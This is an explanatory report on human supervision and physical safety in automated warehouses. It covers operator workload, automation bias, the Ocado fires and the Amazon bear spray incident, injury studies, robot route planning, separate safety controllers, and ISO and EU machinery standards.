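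Sellers' average intervention rates can lead buyers to overestimate how many machines one person can supervise. Körber claims that its system needs one intervention every 300 to 400 picks. If each arm makes 600 picks an hour and each intervention takes 20 seconds, one person could supervise 90 to 120 arms. But a buyer would also need to know how many interventions occurred in the same few minutes. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one person helping ten robots as they learn manipulation tasks would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. The paper extrapolates from measurements of a single robot, and it warns that these averages don't limit how many robots may need help at once or how long they may wait.

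Some problems need a person at the machine. If the repair takes 20 seconds but the walk takes two minutes, each interaction lasts 140 seconds, and the fan-out drops from 30 to about five. *Traversing Supervisor Problem* (2022) models a similar case on a simulated farm, where one supervisor travels to weeding robots that have failed, and gives a method for choosing which one to visit next. A warehouse operator should therefore count requests that need a visit separately from those someone can answer on a screen.

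### Bainbridge's argument

The picks that reach a supervisor are harder than average, because the robot arm handles the easy ones itself. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is a problem, drawing on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where people were expected to take over when automatic control failed.

She argues that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator may lose them after years of watching a screen. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. Yet the operator has to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than routine work.

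The operator also needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand arrived up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly takes over from automatic control has not had that preparation and must act on very little information.

A company may install a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, then ask a person to monitor those decisions. The person can't follow the computer's reasoning in real time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

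She also worried that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. A warehouse could have the same problem. A supervisor who used to pick by hand knows that a half-empty pouch sags when lifted by the corner, but a successor hired to answer requests on a screen may never have held one.

The argument is weaker where machines often need help. Bainbridge accepted that frequent alarms give operators plenty of experience. A supervisor who answers two requests a minute gets practice at choosing grips, but not at clearing a jam or running the area by hand. Someone who oversees a stock-correcting agent that raises one exception a week gets hardly any practice.

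### What experiments say about watching and taking over

Bainbridge cites Mackworth's 1950 finding that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch something on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) used a simulated military flying task to compare full automation with a version in which the computer found the target but the pilot decided whether to fire. Pilots responded faster in a monitoring task when they kept that decision. A warehouse supervisor who regularly makes some of the choices may also stay more alert than one who only watches, although choosing a robot's grip is very different from firing a weapon.

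Watching a machine may not free much attention for other work. *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload, visual behavior, and engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies of partly automated driving with 1,482 participants and found no significant differences in mental workload. A company shouldn't assume that a person who has stopped operating one machine can watch several.

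Automation bias means accepting a machine's output too readily. A supervisor may miss a fault because no alert appeared, or approve the wrong bottle because the robot arm has already highlighted it. Automation bias is hard to measure from ordinary records because a supervisor who agrees with the arm after careful thought leaves the same record as one who agrees without looking.

Takeover experiments compare how people perform when automation works and when it suddenly stops. A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues covered 18 experiments with different amounts of automation. They ranked the results within each experiment and calculated correlations, which run from −1 to +1. More automation went with better performance while the system worked (+0.51) and worse performance when people had to take over (−0.34). People also tended to be less aware of the situation (−0.29), on a measure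 that included errors typical of automation bias. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

Onnasch and colleagues found the greatest harm when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. That change had a very strong negative correlation (−0.90) with how well people took over from the automation, but only two of the experiments in the comparison had measured this. If the result holds, warehouse staff lose more of their ability to step in when software starts choosing pallet moves than when it starts forecasting demand.

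Results varied a good deal between experiments. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes 30 people who dealt with several automation failures in a simulated control task. In the meta-analysis, the amount of automation had almost no relation to how well these participants took over. Li, Wickens and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a picking cell, in which people controlled a simulated robotic arm in routine and abnormal conditions. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but participants were less aware of the situation.

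Jamieson and Skraaning object that most of the 18 experiments tested students on laboratory tasks they could learn in a few hours. Only four used other participants, such as airline pilots and air traffic controllers, and these showed little sign of the trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning also studied licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator of their control room. Automation made no difference to the operators' routine performance or workload, but it improved their awareness of the situation. They set out their case more fully in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020).

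Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the nuclear research had not properly tested the trade-off. The figures Jamieson and Skraaning first gave for their operators partly support this reply, because they include no result for taking over after a breakdown. Nuclear operators also train for faults far more than most warehouse supervisors do. An experienced supervisor who has regular drills may resemble the operators, while a temporary worker in the first week of peak season is probably closer to the students.

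### Support work that nobody counts

A robot can appear to need little help because people other than its official supervisor are helping it. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent more than 120 hours observing delivery robots in two districts of Seoul. The robots seemed to travel alone, but workers in ordinary clothes followed them with controllers, adjusted their routes and dealt with faults. When customers came to collect their orders, the workers hid in nearby buildings and came out only if someone had trouble.

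A count of remote interventions would miss the work that people did around the delivery robots. Shop staff took on work that human couriers used to do. They carried food outside, loaded it, split large orders between several robots and watched a separate app that beeped if they were slow. Street workers moved carts and other obstacles before the robots reached them.

Warehouse robots should be easier to support than street robots, because a company can level its floor, remove kerbs, standardise its containers and keep the public out. Cheon and Shin contrast the open streets they studied with factories and warehouses. The Seoul robots were also part of state-supported demonstrations, which gave their operators a reason to make them look independent. The study is therefore poor evidence of how many attendants a warehouse robot needs.

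Workers on the warehouse floor may also spend time helping the robots. A packer might straighten the bags before they reach the robot arm, and a cleaner might pick up whatever it drops. If each of 20 robot cells needs five minutes of such help an hour, that adds up to 100 minutes an hour, or the work of 1.67 people. With the remote supervisor, that makes 2.67 people for 20 cells, or about seven and a half cells per person. A company can find this extra work by following several robots for a whole shift and recording everyone who touches the machines or their goods.

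### How alerts and shared teams raise capacity

Fan-out depends on how the work is designed as well as on the robot, so a company can raise it. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared three ways for a remote operator to help automated vehicles through road works. Vehicles waited longer as requests became more frequent, but at every request rate they waited least when the operator planned a path for them and most when the operator guided their trajectory. Similarly, a supervisor who marks where a robot arm should grip an item and lets the arm do the rest can move on sooner than one who steers the arm.

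One person can help several robots at once, since each needs only occasional guidance. *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) tested one person guiding four robots that had to push objects aside to reach a target. If every run lasted the full five minutes, 20 runs would take the person 100 minutes one at a time, or 25 minutes in groups of four. Planning took slightly longer when the person guided four robots at once, and slightly fewer attempts succeeded.

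Companies can also pool supervisors. Bush (2015), in *Shared UAV enterprise operator pooling framework (SUAVE)*, used a queueing model for drone operators who share a fleet, and the same method works for picking cells. If five supervisors each have 20 cells of their own, the average wait is 40 seconds. If all five answer requests from any of the 100 cells, the average wait falls to about four seconds, because a request waits only when all five are busy.

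The company could use this gain to give the team more cells. With 135 cells, or 27 per person, the average wait would still be only about 30 seconds, but each supervisor would be busy 90% of the time, well above the 70% at which Cummings and Mitchell report worse performance. Experiments and simulations by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo also suggest that people who share robots may be more effective below their maximum capacity. Pooling doesn't help much if the refill pouch reaches every cell on the same day. With 100 cells, requests would then rise to 20 a minute, but the team could answer only 15.

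When several requests share a cause, a single command to the whole group works better. The supervisor could send all refill pouches to manual stations, which would remove the extra requests at once. Perkins (2025) found in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* that group commands let people manage more robots but made individual robots harder to see and direct. If one arm had asked for help because of a split suction cup rather than the pouches, the supervisor might take longer to notice.

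### What a supervisor needs

Supervision can prevent harm only if the person has time to think. A company can plan for its busiest hours, keep supervisors busy less than 70% of the time and decide in advance what happens when requests exceed capacity. For example, once six requests (about two minutes' work) are waiting, the cells could send further doubtful items straight to a manual station. Shifts can overlap by 15 minutes so that the next supervisor learns which products are causing trouble. Bainbridge argued that only a reliable automatic response can handle a failure that develops within seconds.

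Supervisors also need information about the whole group of machines. If 35 of the last 50 requests concern the same pouch, the screen should show that in one line, because 35 separate alerts would hide the pattern. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can conceal a growing fault by compensating for it. For example, an arm with a leaking suction cup may keep succeeding on the third attempt, so the software should report a rise in retries before the arm starts to fail.

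Displays that show people what the automation is doing don't always help. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) describes experiments in which such displays helped people work with automated components, but the researchers could not repeat the result for automation that carried out procedures. A company that buys an AI agent with an explanation panel should test whether supervisors find more errors with the panel than without it.

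A supervisor who sees a problem must have the authority to act on it. She should be able to stop all 20 arms from picking the pouch immediately, without asking an engineer or a shift manager. The company should also avoid judging her only by picks per hour, because stopping a machine would then hurt her rating even when she was right to do it.

Training has to prepare supervisors for faults nobody has seen before. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. She recommended teaching general strategies, with practice on simulators. A warehouse trainer could replay a past failure without revealing its cause and ask the supervisor to work out whether the goods, the gripper or the stock record was at fault.

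Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift to maintain their manual skills. For a picking supervisor, half an hour at a manual station would take about 6% of an eight-hour shift and give her a break from the screen. The site could also run one area by hand for an hour each month, so that managers can check whether they still have enough trained pickers, working scanners and printed lists to get orders out when the software is down.

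## What does the software miss about the physical site?

A supervisor who spends half an hour at a manual station will see things that never appear on her screen, such as a split carton, rainwater blown in under a dock door, or a cage of empty boxes left in an aisle.

A warehouse management system updates its record only when someone scans a label or types a number, or when a sensor sends a reading. If a driver puts a pallet in aisle 4 but scans the label for a location in aisle 3, the record shows the pallet in aisle 3 and an empty space in aisle 4. The software may then send a second pallet to a space that is already full. Other entries are wrong from the first day, such as a carton weight that someone copied from the wrong line of a supplier's spreadsheet. A stock record may also have no field for a torn bag or a wet floor.

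Blocked aisles can also go unrecorded. *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the Senate HELP Committee's majority staff, describes packages piling up on the floors of Amazon warehouses, where they can trip workers and block exits. A mobile robot may detect such a pile and drive around it while the central map still shows a clear aisle. People are even harder to track. A cleaner may take a shortcut through a robot area, or a technician may kneel behind a charger to find a loose cable, and neither scans anything on the way in.

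### One wrong weight

Suppose a clerk adds a new shampoo to the software and enters 1.1 kilograms, the weight of one bottle, as the weight of a carton of twelve. A carton weighs 13.2 kilograms. A pallet of 60 cartons weighs 817 kilograms, including 25 for the pallet itself, but the software calculates 91.

The software treats the pallet as light and sends it to a free location eight metres up, where the rack can hold 500 kilograms. The driverless forklift is allowed to move pallets under 800 kilograms without approval. The software checks both limits, but it uses 91 kilograms as the pallet's weight. The forklift can lift 1,200 kilograms near the ground and only 600 at eight metres, because a load high on the mast tips it more easily. As the forklift pushes the pallet out over the rack, it pitches forward and the pallet slides off the forks.

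| Stage | Where a worker could notice | Where a sensor could notice |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk enters the weight | The clerk, by checking the supplier's delivery note | A scale at the desk where staff measure new products |
| The pallet arrives | A dock worker who lifts a carton | A floor scale, which would show 817 kg |
| The software chooses a location | A supervisor who realises that a full pallet of liquid can't weigh 91 kg | Nowhere, because the software only compares stored numbers |
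| The forklift lifts the pallet | A driver, if the truck had one, who would feel it strain | A load sensor in the forks |
| The pallet falls | Anyone nearby, too late | A tilt sensor, also too late |

Requiring approval would add little protection, because the supervisor's screen shows the same recorded weight of 91 kilograms. A dock scale is better because its reading doesn't depend on the record, but that reading must be able to stop the next step. If the scale only prints a ticket that nobody reads, the pallet will still be lifted.

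A dock worker who notices that a pallet is heavier than recorded and puts it on the ground prevents one accident, but the software will send the next delivery eight metres up unless somebody corrects the record.

### Andover, 2019

Ocado, a British online grocer, had a warehouse in Andover, Hampshire, where robots ran along the top of two storage grids. Each grid was about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and six metres high, and Ocado had not designed them for people to enter. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) describes the fire there on 5 February 2019, based partly on Ocado's camera footage.

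At 01:41 an electrical arc started a fire while a robot was charging. A system that sampled the building's air for signs of fire failed to detect it. An engineer saw the fire at 02:15. Ocado's engineers tried to deal with it themselves and did not call the fire service. The sprinklers came on at 02:26. Staff then turned them off for five minutes, and the fire grew significantly while they were off. When staff found the fire still burning, they turned the sprinklers back on and called for help, about an hour after the fire had started.

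By then the fire was deep inside a densely packed grid that firefighters could not enter. They fought it for four days, residents had to leave their homes, and the building was a total loss. BBC News' *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* reports that the fire cost Ocado £100 million and that the company planned to cut 400 jobs.

Ocado, its insurer and the fire service investigated and concluded that a fault in a battery charging unit had set fire to a robot's plastic lid, according to Euronews (2019). The unit stood at the edge of the grid for room-temperature goods. Logistics Manager reports that the chilled grid already had heat sensors and that Ocado intended to add them to the room-temperature grid.

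The fire authority named the lack of effective automatic detection, the late call and the sprinkler shut-off as factors in the fire's growth. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Presentation* (2019), a second report that September, concluded that firefighters could not have saved the building after the late call and the shut-off. This conclusion deserves some caution because the fire service was partly judging its own performance. It also leaves open what would have happened if someone had called at 02:15.

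The evidence doesn't consistently favor people or machines. An engineer found a fire that the detection system had missed, but staff then switched off the sprinklers, which were working. AI seems to have had little to do with the fire. The fault was electrical, and better routing software would not have prevented it.

### Erith, 2021

Two years later, a fire broke out on the grid of another Ocado warehouse, in Erith, south-east London. London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) records a call at 12:42 on 16 July. About 800 staff had left the building before the first crew arrived, and nobody reported an injury. About 100 firefighters attended and had the fire under control at 02:17 the next morning, more than 13 hours after the call.

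Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributes the fire to a collision between three robots. Ocado said the evacuation and sprinklers had worked and the fire had damaged less than 1% of the grid. It credited its fire containment measures, many of which it had introduced after its 2019 safety review.

The morning after the fire, the Brigade still listed the cause as under investigation, so the explanation comes only from Ocado. The company did not say why the robots collided. The routing software might have sent them to the same place, but a lost radio signal, a failed brake or a worn wheel could have caused the collision instead. Ocado also did not say who or what first noticed the fire.

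Leaving the sprinklers on and calling the fire service promptly probably helped at Erith, but the outcome there doesn't prove that Ocado had fixed the problems at Andover. The Erith fire started in the middle of the day, with hundreds of people in the building, while the Andover fire started before two in the morning. The fires also had different causes. The damage to the business at Erith was greater than the small share of the grid that burned suggests. InternetRetailing's *Erith fulfilment centre fire costs Ocado an estimated £35m in lost revenue* (2021) covers the interruption that followed.

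### Robbinsville, 2018

On 5 December 2018, an automated machine at an Amazon warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, punctured a nine-ounce can of bear repellent. The spray spread through a confined area on the third floor, according to NJ.com's *OSHA investigates Amazon warehouse bear spray accident that left worker critical* (2018). KCUR (2018) reports that at least 54 workers in the ventilated building, which covers about 1.3 million square feet, had burning throats and eyes and trouble breathing.

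Ambulances took 24 workers to hospital, one in critical condition, and another 30 were treated at the warehouse, a township official told ABC News. Amazon said all of those in hospital would be out within 24 hours and that it had begun a full investigation. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, opened its own investigation, which could take up to six months, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. reviewing robot accident that injured Amazon workers* (2018).

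The ABC News story *24 Amazon workers sent to hospital after robot accidentally unleashes bear spray* (Youn, 2018) has "robot" in its headline, but the official spoke of "an automated machine", which could mean anything from a conveyor to a robotic arm. These early accounts are poor evidence about AI because they don't establish whether software made a bad decision, whether the can was already in the wrong place, or whether the machine detected that it had pierced anything.

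A stock record can leave out important information about a product. It might show a can of pressurised irritant only as a small, light cylinder, much like a can of shaving foam. If the record also marked the hazard, the software could keep the can away from machines that grip or crush, and tell staff which area to leave if it burst. A worker who knows the product could supply that information before a machine handles it.

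### Fewer severe injuries, more strains

Lifting, falls and repeated movements hurt warehouse workers far more often than fires do, and robots affect all three. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) found that warehouses with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries than those without, but 77% more non-severe ones. The study covered more than 140 US Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2020, according to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Severe injuries were those that made people miss work, such as broken bones and bad falls, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025). Non-severe injuries included sprains, strains and repetitive motion problems, which often led to lighter duties.

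The record of an earlier version, by Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood (2023), gives the method as "difference-in-differences-in-differences". Like the earlier example of labour hours at two warehouses, this method compares changes at each kind of site. A third comparison, for example between busy and ordinary periods, can remove some other differences that change over time. But nobody assigned robots to warehouses at random, and the researchers describe their results as associations.

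Simpler comparisons have produced conflicting results. The news organisation Reveal found that the serious injury rate from 2016 to 2019 was 50% higher at Amazon warehouses with robots, Engadget reports. A union coalition found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, 54% more than at non-robotic sites, according to OnLabor. Amazon disputed Reveal's definition of a serious injury and said that the recovery time it grants had inflated the numbers, according to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses* (2020). Amazon has since said that its robotic sites had lower rates of recordable and lost-time incidents in 2022.

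Different definitions of "serious" may explain part of the conflict. If a traditional warehouse has two severe and four non-severe injuries per 100 workers each year, the study's percentages imply 1.2 severe and 7.1 non-severe injuries at a similar robotic one. The serious injury rate rises by 38% if "serious" covers both kinds, but falls by 40% if it covers only injuries that cause missed work. With these percentages, total injuries fall only if severe injuries start out nearly twice as common as non-severe ones. Amazon's figures for 2022 also come from a later period and compare sites that may handle very different goods. A non-robotic warehouse that handles heavy items such as sofas would probably have a high injury rate regardless of how Amazon used robots elsewhere.

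Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries to a faster pace of work. Suppose a picker spends 26 seconds walking to each item and ten seconds reaching for it. She picks 100 items an hour and spends about 17 minutes of that hour reaching. If robots bring the shelves to her and she picks an item every 12 seconds, she picks 300 an hour and reaches for 50 minutes. The robots have removed the long walks and the risk of colliding with a forklift on the way, but her shoulder makes three times as many movements and gets little rest.

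That increase is at the upper end of what workers have described. The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers, some of whom reported pick rates two to three times higher at robotic sites. Workers found the job less physically exhausting but more repetitive. Non-severe injuries rose most at busy times such as Amazon's Prime Day sales and the winter holidays, which is consistent with a faster pace contributing to injuries.

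According to the Senate HELP Committee, an internal Amazon study called Project Elderwand identified a maximum picking rate to prevent back injuries and found that workers regularly exceeded it, but Amazon declined to impose the limit. Because Amazon supplied few documents, the committee's staff relied heavily on workers' evidence, which they expected the company to dispute.

A company can keep much of the benefit of robots while reducing the strain on workers. At 200 items an hour, the picker in the example would still pick twice as many as before, but would reach for 33 minutes instead of 50. She could also change tasks during the shift. Someone has to ask her how her shoulder feels, because at the faster pace the software will record 300 successful picks an hour whether or not it hurts. A company that tracks only days off work could also miss the problem.

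### When a model leaves out people

Mobile robots can also hit people, and software that plans their routes may not account for this. *CARVS* (Li, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) presents a method for assigning tasks and routes to robots that carry plastic totes through a warehouse. Human pickers fill the totes, and packers empty them. If the software takes more than one second to plan the next moves for all the robots, every robot stands still until the next step.

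The model counts only collisions between robots and assumes that workers do not block a robot's path. The planner receives no information about where workers are walking, only a signal that a robot is waiting for a worker or exchanging goods with one. Li and colleagues explain that most warehouses do not track workers' positions in real time because the equipment would add significant cost. They call collisions with people "negligible" because the robots reliably detect and avoid anyone nearby, and workers can easily step through the gap between a robot and the shelves.

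The researchers tested the method in a simulation with 50 workers and up to 100 robots, partly on maps of real warehouses. Simulated workers avoided the robots and walked at 1.5 metres a second, twice the robots' speed. Each exchange of goods took exactly ten seconds. On one map with 100 robots, the method missed about 91% fewer planning deadlines than a simpler one that sends each robot to the nearest task. This is useful evidence about congestion but not about injuries, because robots in this simulation cannot hit people, however bad their routes are.

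The assumption is reasonable for comparing routing methods, provided that every real robot has its own safeguard that stops it for a person regardless of the planner's commands. It is also easier to defend where robots are slow and light, floors are dry and aisles are wide enough for passing.

Even then, "negligible" has to be defined with a number. If 100 robots each pass a worker 20 times an hour, for 16 hours a day and 300 days a year, they have 9.6 million encounters a year. One contact in a million encounters would still mean about ten contacts a year. Whether that matters depends on how severe the contacts are, which could range from a nudged boot to a crushed foot.

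A wet floor can undermine the first reason. At the simulation's speed of 0.75 metres a second, a robot that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at one metre per second squared stops in about half a metre. If spilled shampoo reduces its braking to 0.3 metres per second squared, it needs almost 1.2 metres and may hit the worker even if it detects her.

The second reason depends on the gap, which can be measured. The assumption would fail at a site where workers turn sideways or climb onto a shelf to get past a robot, or where a carton sticking out of a tote closes the gap. It would also fail if robots did not detect a person kneeling at a low shelf, or if they often had to brake hard for people coming around a corner. A single contact between a robot and a person would be reason to investigate, even if nobody was hurt.

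Other planning software does account for people. *Human Intention Recognition for Human Aware Planning in Integrated Warehouse Systems* (2020) describes a planner that predicts where a worker will go if she leaves her assigned path, and moves robots out of her way or stops them. Compared with other methods, it reduced encounters between robots and people by 91% and increased total deliveries by 28%. It requires data on the worker's location, which many warehouses have chosen not to buy. Prediction makes each robot's own safety system step in less often, but the researchers still assumed that every robot had one, since a loaded robot can weigh up to 1,000 kilograms.

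### The walk before wider permission

Suppose the warehouse operator wants to let the driverless forklift, which works in aisles 1 to 20, also work in aisles 21 to 30. First, people who work in the new aisles should walk through them with a copy of the digital record. A night-shift driver, a picker and a cleaner will probably notice more between them than the manager who proposed the change, and they have less reason to overlook problems. They should go during the hours when the forklift will be allowed there, once when the site is quiet, once when it is busy, and again after heavy rain.

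The table gives an example of what they might record. The sample sizes are invented.

| Subject | What staff record | What would delay the permission |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | What is actually in 60 locations, including ten that the record shows as empty | Pallets in "empty" locations |
| Weights | The measured weight of one carton from each of 20 products, starting with liquids | Any error that would change where the software stores a pallet |
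| Packaging | Torn film, leaning pallets, and aerosols or other goods that could burst | Hazardous goods without a warning in the record |
| Floors and aisles | Wet patches, debris, blocked exits, and the narrowest gap beside a loaded vehicle | Any place where a person cannot get clear |
| People | Where everyone really walks, including cleaners, technicians and visiting drivers | A regular short cut through the vehicle's route |
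| Fire | What detects heat at each charger, who calls the fire service, and who can turn off the sprinklers | No working detector, or staff who give different answers |
| Strain | Pick rates, sore joints and moves to lighter duties | A rise in complaints since the last increase in pace |

For each problem, staff should note the time, take a photograph, check whether the software's record shows it and estimate how long it had been there. A pallet that blocks an exit for a minute during unloading is different from one that has stood there all week. If the records for three of the 60 locations are wrong and the ten aisles have 2,000 locations, about 100 records are probably wrong, and the company should count the stock before the forklift uses those records.

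Workers may hesitate to report a pallet blocking an exit if their own team left it there, or a sore shoulder if they fear losing shifts. The company could let them report privately to a safety representative, who would pass on the problem without the worker's name.

Someone then has to decide whether to fix each problem or change the operating limits. A cleaner can mop up a puddle from a broken bottle, and nothing else needs to change. If rain comes in under the same dock door every week, the company should repair the door or keep the forklift out of aisle 24 in wet weather.

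## Which protections must work when the AI is wrong, and what does the law require?

A warehouse operator needs protections that still work when the planning software is wrong. For example, if aisle 24 is closed in wet weather and somebody forgets to enter the closure, a driverless forklift will drive in, and a cleaner may be standing there. Engineers call these protections safety functions and design them to a required reliability. Each does one narrow job, such as stopping the truck when a person is in its path.

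### Keeping the brake separate from the planner

A planning program may command the forklift to drive down aisle 24 at two metres a second, but the motors run only while a separate safety controller allows it. This controller runs a short, fixed program that takes the truck's speed from wheel sensors and a signal from a laser scanner near the floor. If the truck exceeds its speed limit, or something enters the scanner's protected zone, the controller applies the brakes. These checks don't depend on why the planner chose the route, so they protect the cleaner equally well whether the planner used an old map or a language model misinterpreted its instructions.

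This works only if the same error can't affect both layers. The safety controller must not rely on the stock record, which listed an 817-kilogram pallet as 91 kilograms. If the controller uses a load sensor in the forks and blocks loads over 600 kilograms from being lifted to eight metres, it will stop that lift whatever weight the record shows. The planner must also be unable to switch off the scanner or raise the speed limit.

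The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), legally requires much of this. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine's learning nor its users may change those limits in a way that could create a hazard. An autonomous vehicle's control system must also carry out its safety functions by itself, even when a person is giving it orders remotely. These functions should therefore keep the truck from hitting someone whether the mistake comes from the planner or from a remote supervisor who misreads a camera image.

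Safety functions allow a company to use a planner that nobody could prove to be safe, but they protect only against the dangers that engineers foresaw. A scanner won't detect that the forks are about to pierce an aerosol can, and a speed limit doesn't help a picker whose shoulder hurts.

### A forklift meets a picker

Suppose the forklift is travelling at two metres a second when a picker steps into the aisle ahead. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of one metre per second squared, it needs 2.6 metres to stop. With a 0.4-metre margin, the protective zone has to reach three metres ahead.

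Stopping hard whenever someone crosses an aisle would waste time and shake the load, so a longer outer zone makes the truck slow down first. If a picker is six metres away, the truck brakes to half a metre a second, which takes about 2.5 metres. At that speed it can stop in less than 0.3 metres, and the controller can shorten the protective zone to match. The truck then passes slowly if she steps aside and stops if she doesn't.

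If a picker steps out from behind a rack two metres ahead of a truck at full speed, the truck would still be moving at about 1.1 metres a second when it reached her. The scanner can't detect people through the rack, so the truck has to approach that corner more slowly. At 1.5 metres a second, it would stop in about 1.6 metres. The safety controller should enforce this lower limit because the planner's map may be wrong. A marker in the floor, for example, could trigger the limit as the truck passes. On a wet floor that halves its braking, the truck needs 4.6 metres to stop from full speed, so the three-metre zone is too short.

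Once the truck has stopped, it needs a rule for moving again. If the picker walks away, the truck can sound a warning, wait a few seconds and continue. The Machinery Regulation allows a machine in automatic mode to restart without a person's help only if this creates no hazard. If the bumper has touched something or the scanner reports a fault, somebody should walk around the truck before it moves, because the picker may be crouching beside a wheel, where the forward zone doesn't reach.

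### Emergency stops and unsafe stops

An emergency stop button works only after someone has noticed the danger and reached the button. If that takes two seconds, a truck moving at two metres a second travels four metres before it begins to brake. The Machinery Regulation requires emergency stops on most machines, but only as a backup to other safeguards. Releasing the button may make a restart possible but must not itself restart the machine.

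The button doesn't replace supervision either. Pressing it may prevent several collisions at the same corner, but the corner stays as dangerous as before. A supervisor who sees that the truck has braked hard there every night for a week can have its speed limit lowered at that corner.

Stopping can also cause harm. If a forklift brakes sharply with a pallet raised eight metres, the load can tip the truck forward. Cutting the power to a suction gripper may make it drop its load. A truck that stops in the wrong place can block a fire exit or keep a fire door from closing.

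IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three kinds of stop. In a category 0 stop, the controller cuts power to the motors immediately. In a category 1 stop, it brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. In a category 2 stop, it leaves the power on so that a gripper can keep hold of its load. An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1. For a truck with a raised pallet, a gentle category 1 stop is usually safer than an abrupt stop, but it takes more distance, so the protective zone has to be longer.

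Fire needs its own rule. When the alarm sounds, trucks near an exit or a fire door might first move clear of it at walking pace, with their scanners working, and then stop. The company should test this with the wireless network switched off, because a fire may cut the link that carries the command. Under the Machinery Regulation, a loss of power or network connection must not create a hazard, and the machine must not drop what it is holding.

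### What performance level d means

ISO 13849-1 grades the safety-related parts of control systems from performance level a, the lowest, to e. ISO's standard for driverless trucks requires level d for detecting people. That level corresponds to a rate of between one dangerous failure per ten million hours and one per million hours. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the safety function unable to act when someone needs it.

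If 100 trucks each run 16 hours a day, 300 days a year, they run a total of 480,000 hours a year. At level d, their person-detection systems would together have between 0.048 and 0.48 dangerous failures a year, or one every two to 21 years. Many of those failures would hurt nobody, because a self-check or an inspection could find the fault before anyone walked in front of the truck.

AI models that recognise people usually can't support such a figure. If a camera-based model recognises people in 99.99% of encounters and a truck meets 20 people an hour, the model would miss someone on average once every 500 hours, which is 2,000 times as often as the upper limit for level d. The comparison is rough because the standard's rate counts equipment faults, not people whom working equipment fails to recognise. Still, it helps explain why engineers tend to leave the final stop to a laser scanner and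 use AI earlier, to slow the truck or choose another route.

Engineers reach level d with duplicated circuits, self-checks and reliable components. They calculate the failure rate largely from data on those components, since testing alone would take too long.

A level describes how reliably a function works, but not whether it is the right function. A scanner can meet level d and still miss a picker who leans into the truck's path above the scanner's beam. Mantis Robotics (2026), which sells a fast robotic arm that works without a fence, advertises 47 safety functions, all certified to level d, compared with 17 in the most common robots. A buyer would learn more from what each function detects, and at what distance, than from the number of functions.

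### Which standard covers which machine

One warehouse may need several standards, because each covers one kind of machine and is written for particular companies. "Integrator" in the table below means the company that combines machines into a working installation.

| Standard | Machines | Whom it addresses | What it mainly requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks, including forklifts | Manufacturers, and those who prepare the site | Reliable braking, speed control and detection of people; suitable clearances along the route |
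| R15.08-1 (2020) | Industrial mobile robots, with or without an arm | Manufacturers | A risk assessment, and safety functions built into the robot |
| R15.08-2 (2023) | Installations that use those robots | Integrators | A risk assessment of the robots' actual tasks, routes and surroundings |
| ISO 10218-1 (2025) | Industrial robots, such as picking arms | Manufacturers | Safe stopping, limits on movement, and functions with stated reliability |
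| ISO 10218-2 (2025) | Robot cells and applications | Integrators | Safeguards for the whole cell, including the gripper and the goods |

ISO 3691-4 uses two cylinders to test whether a truck detects people. One is 70 millimetres across and stands upright, like a leg, and the other is 200 millimetres across and lies on the floor, like somebody who has fallen. The standard normally requires half a metre of clearance on each side of the truck's route, and sets stricter conditions where there is less. A truck that met the standard at the factory can therefore become unsafe if the warehouse operator later adds a rack beside its route.

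The R15.08 standards are American and cover robots that choose their own way around obstacles. A third part, for companies that use the robots, was still in preparation when the second was published. A comparable standard for industrial mobile robots from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), ISO 26058-1, was still a working draft in June 2026. It excludes industrial trucks, which ISO 3691-4 covers.

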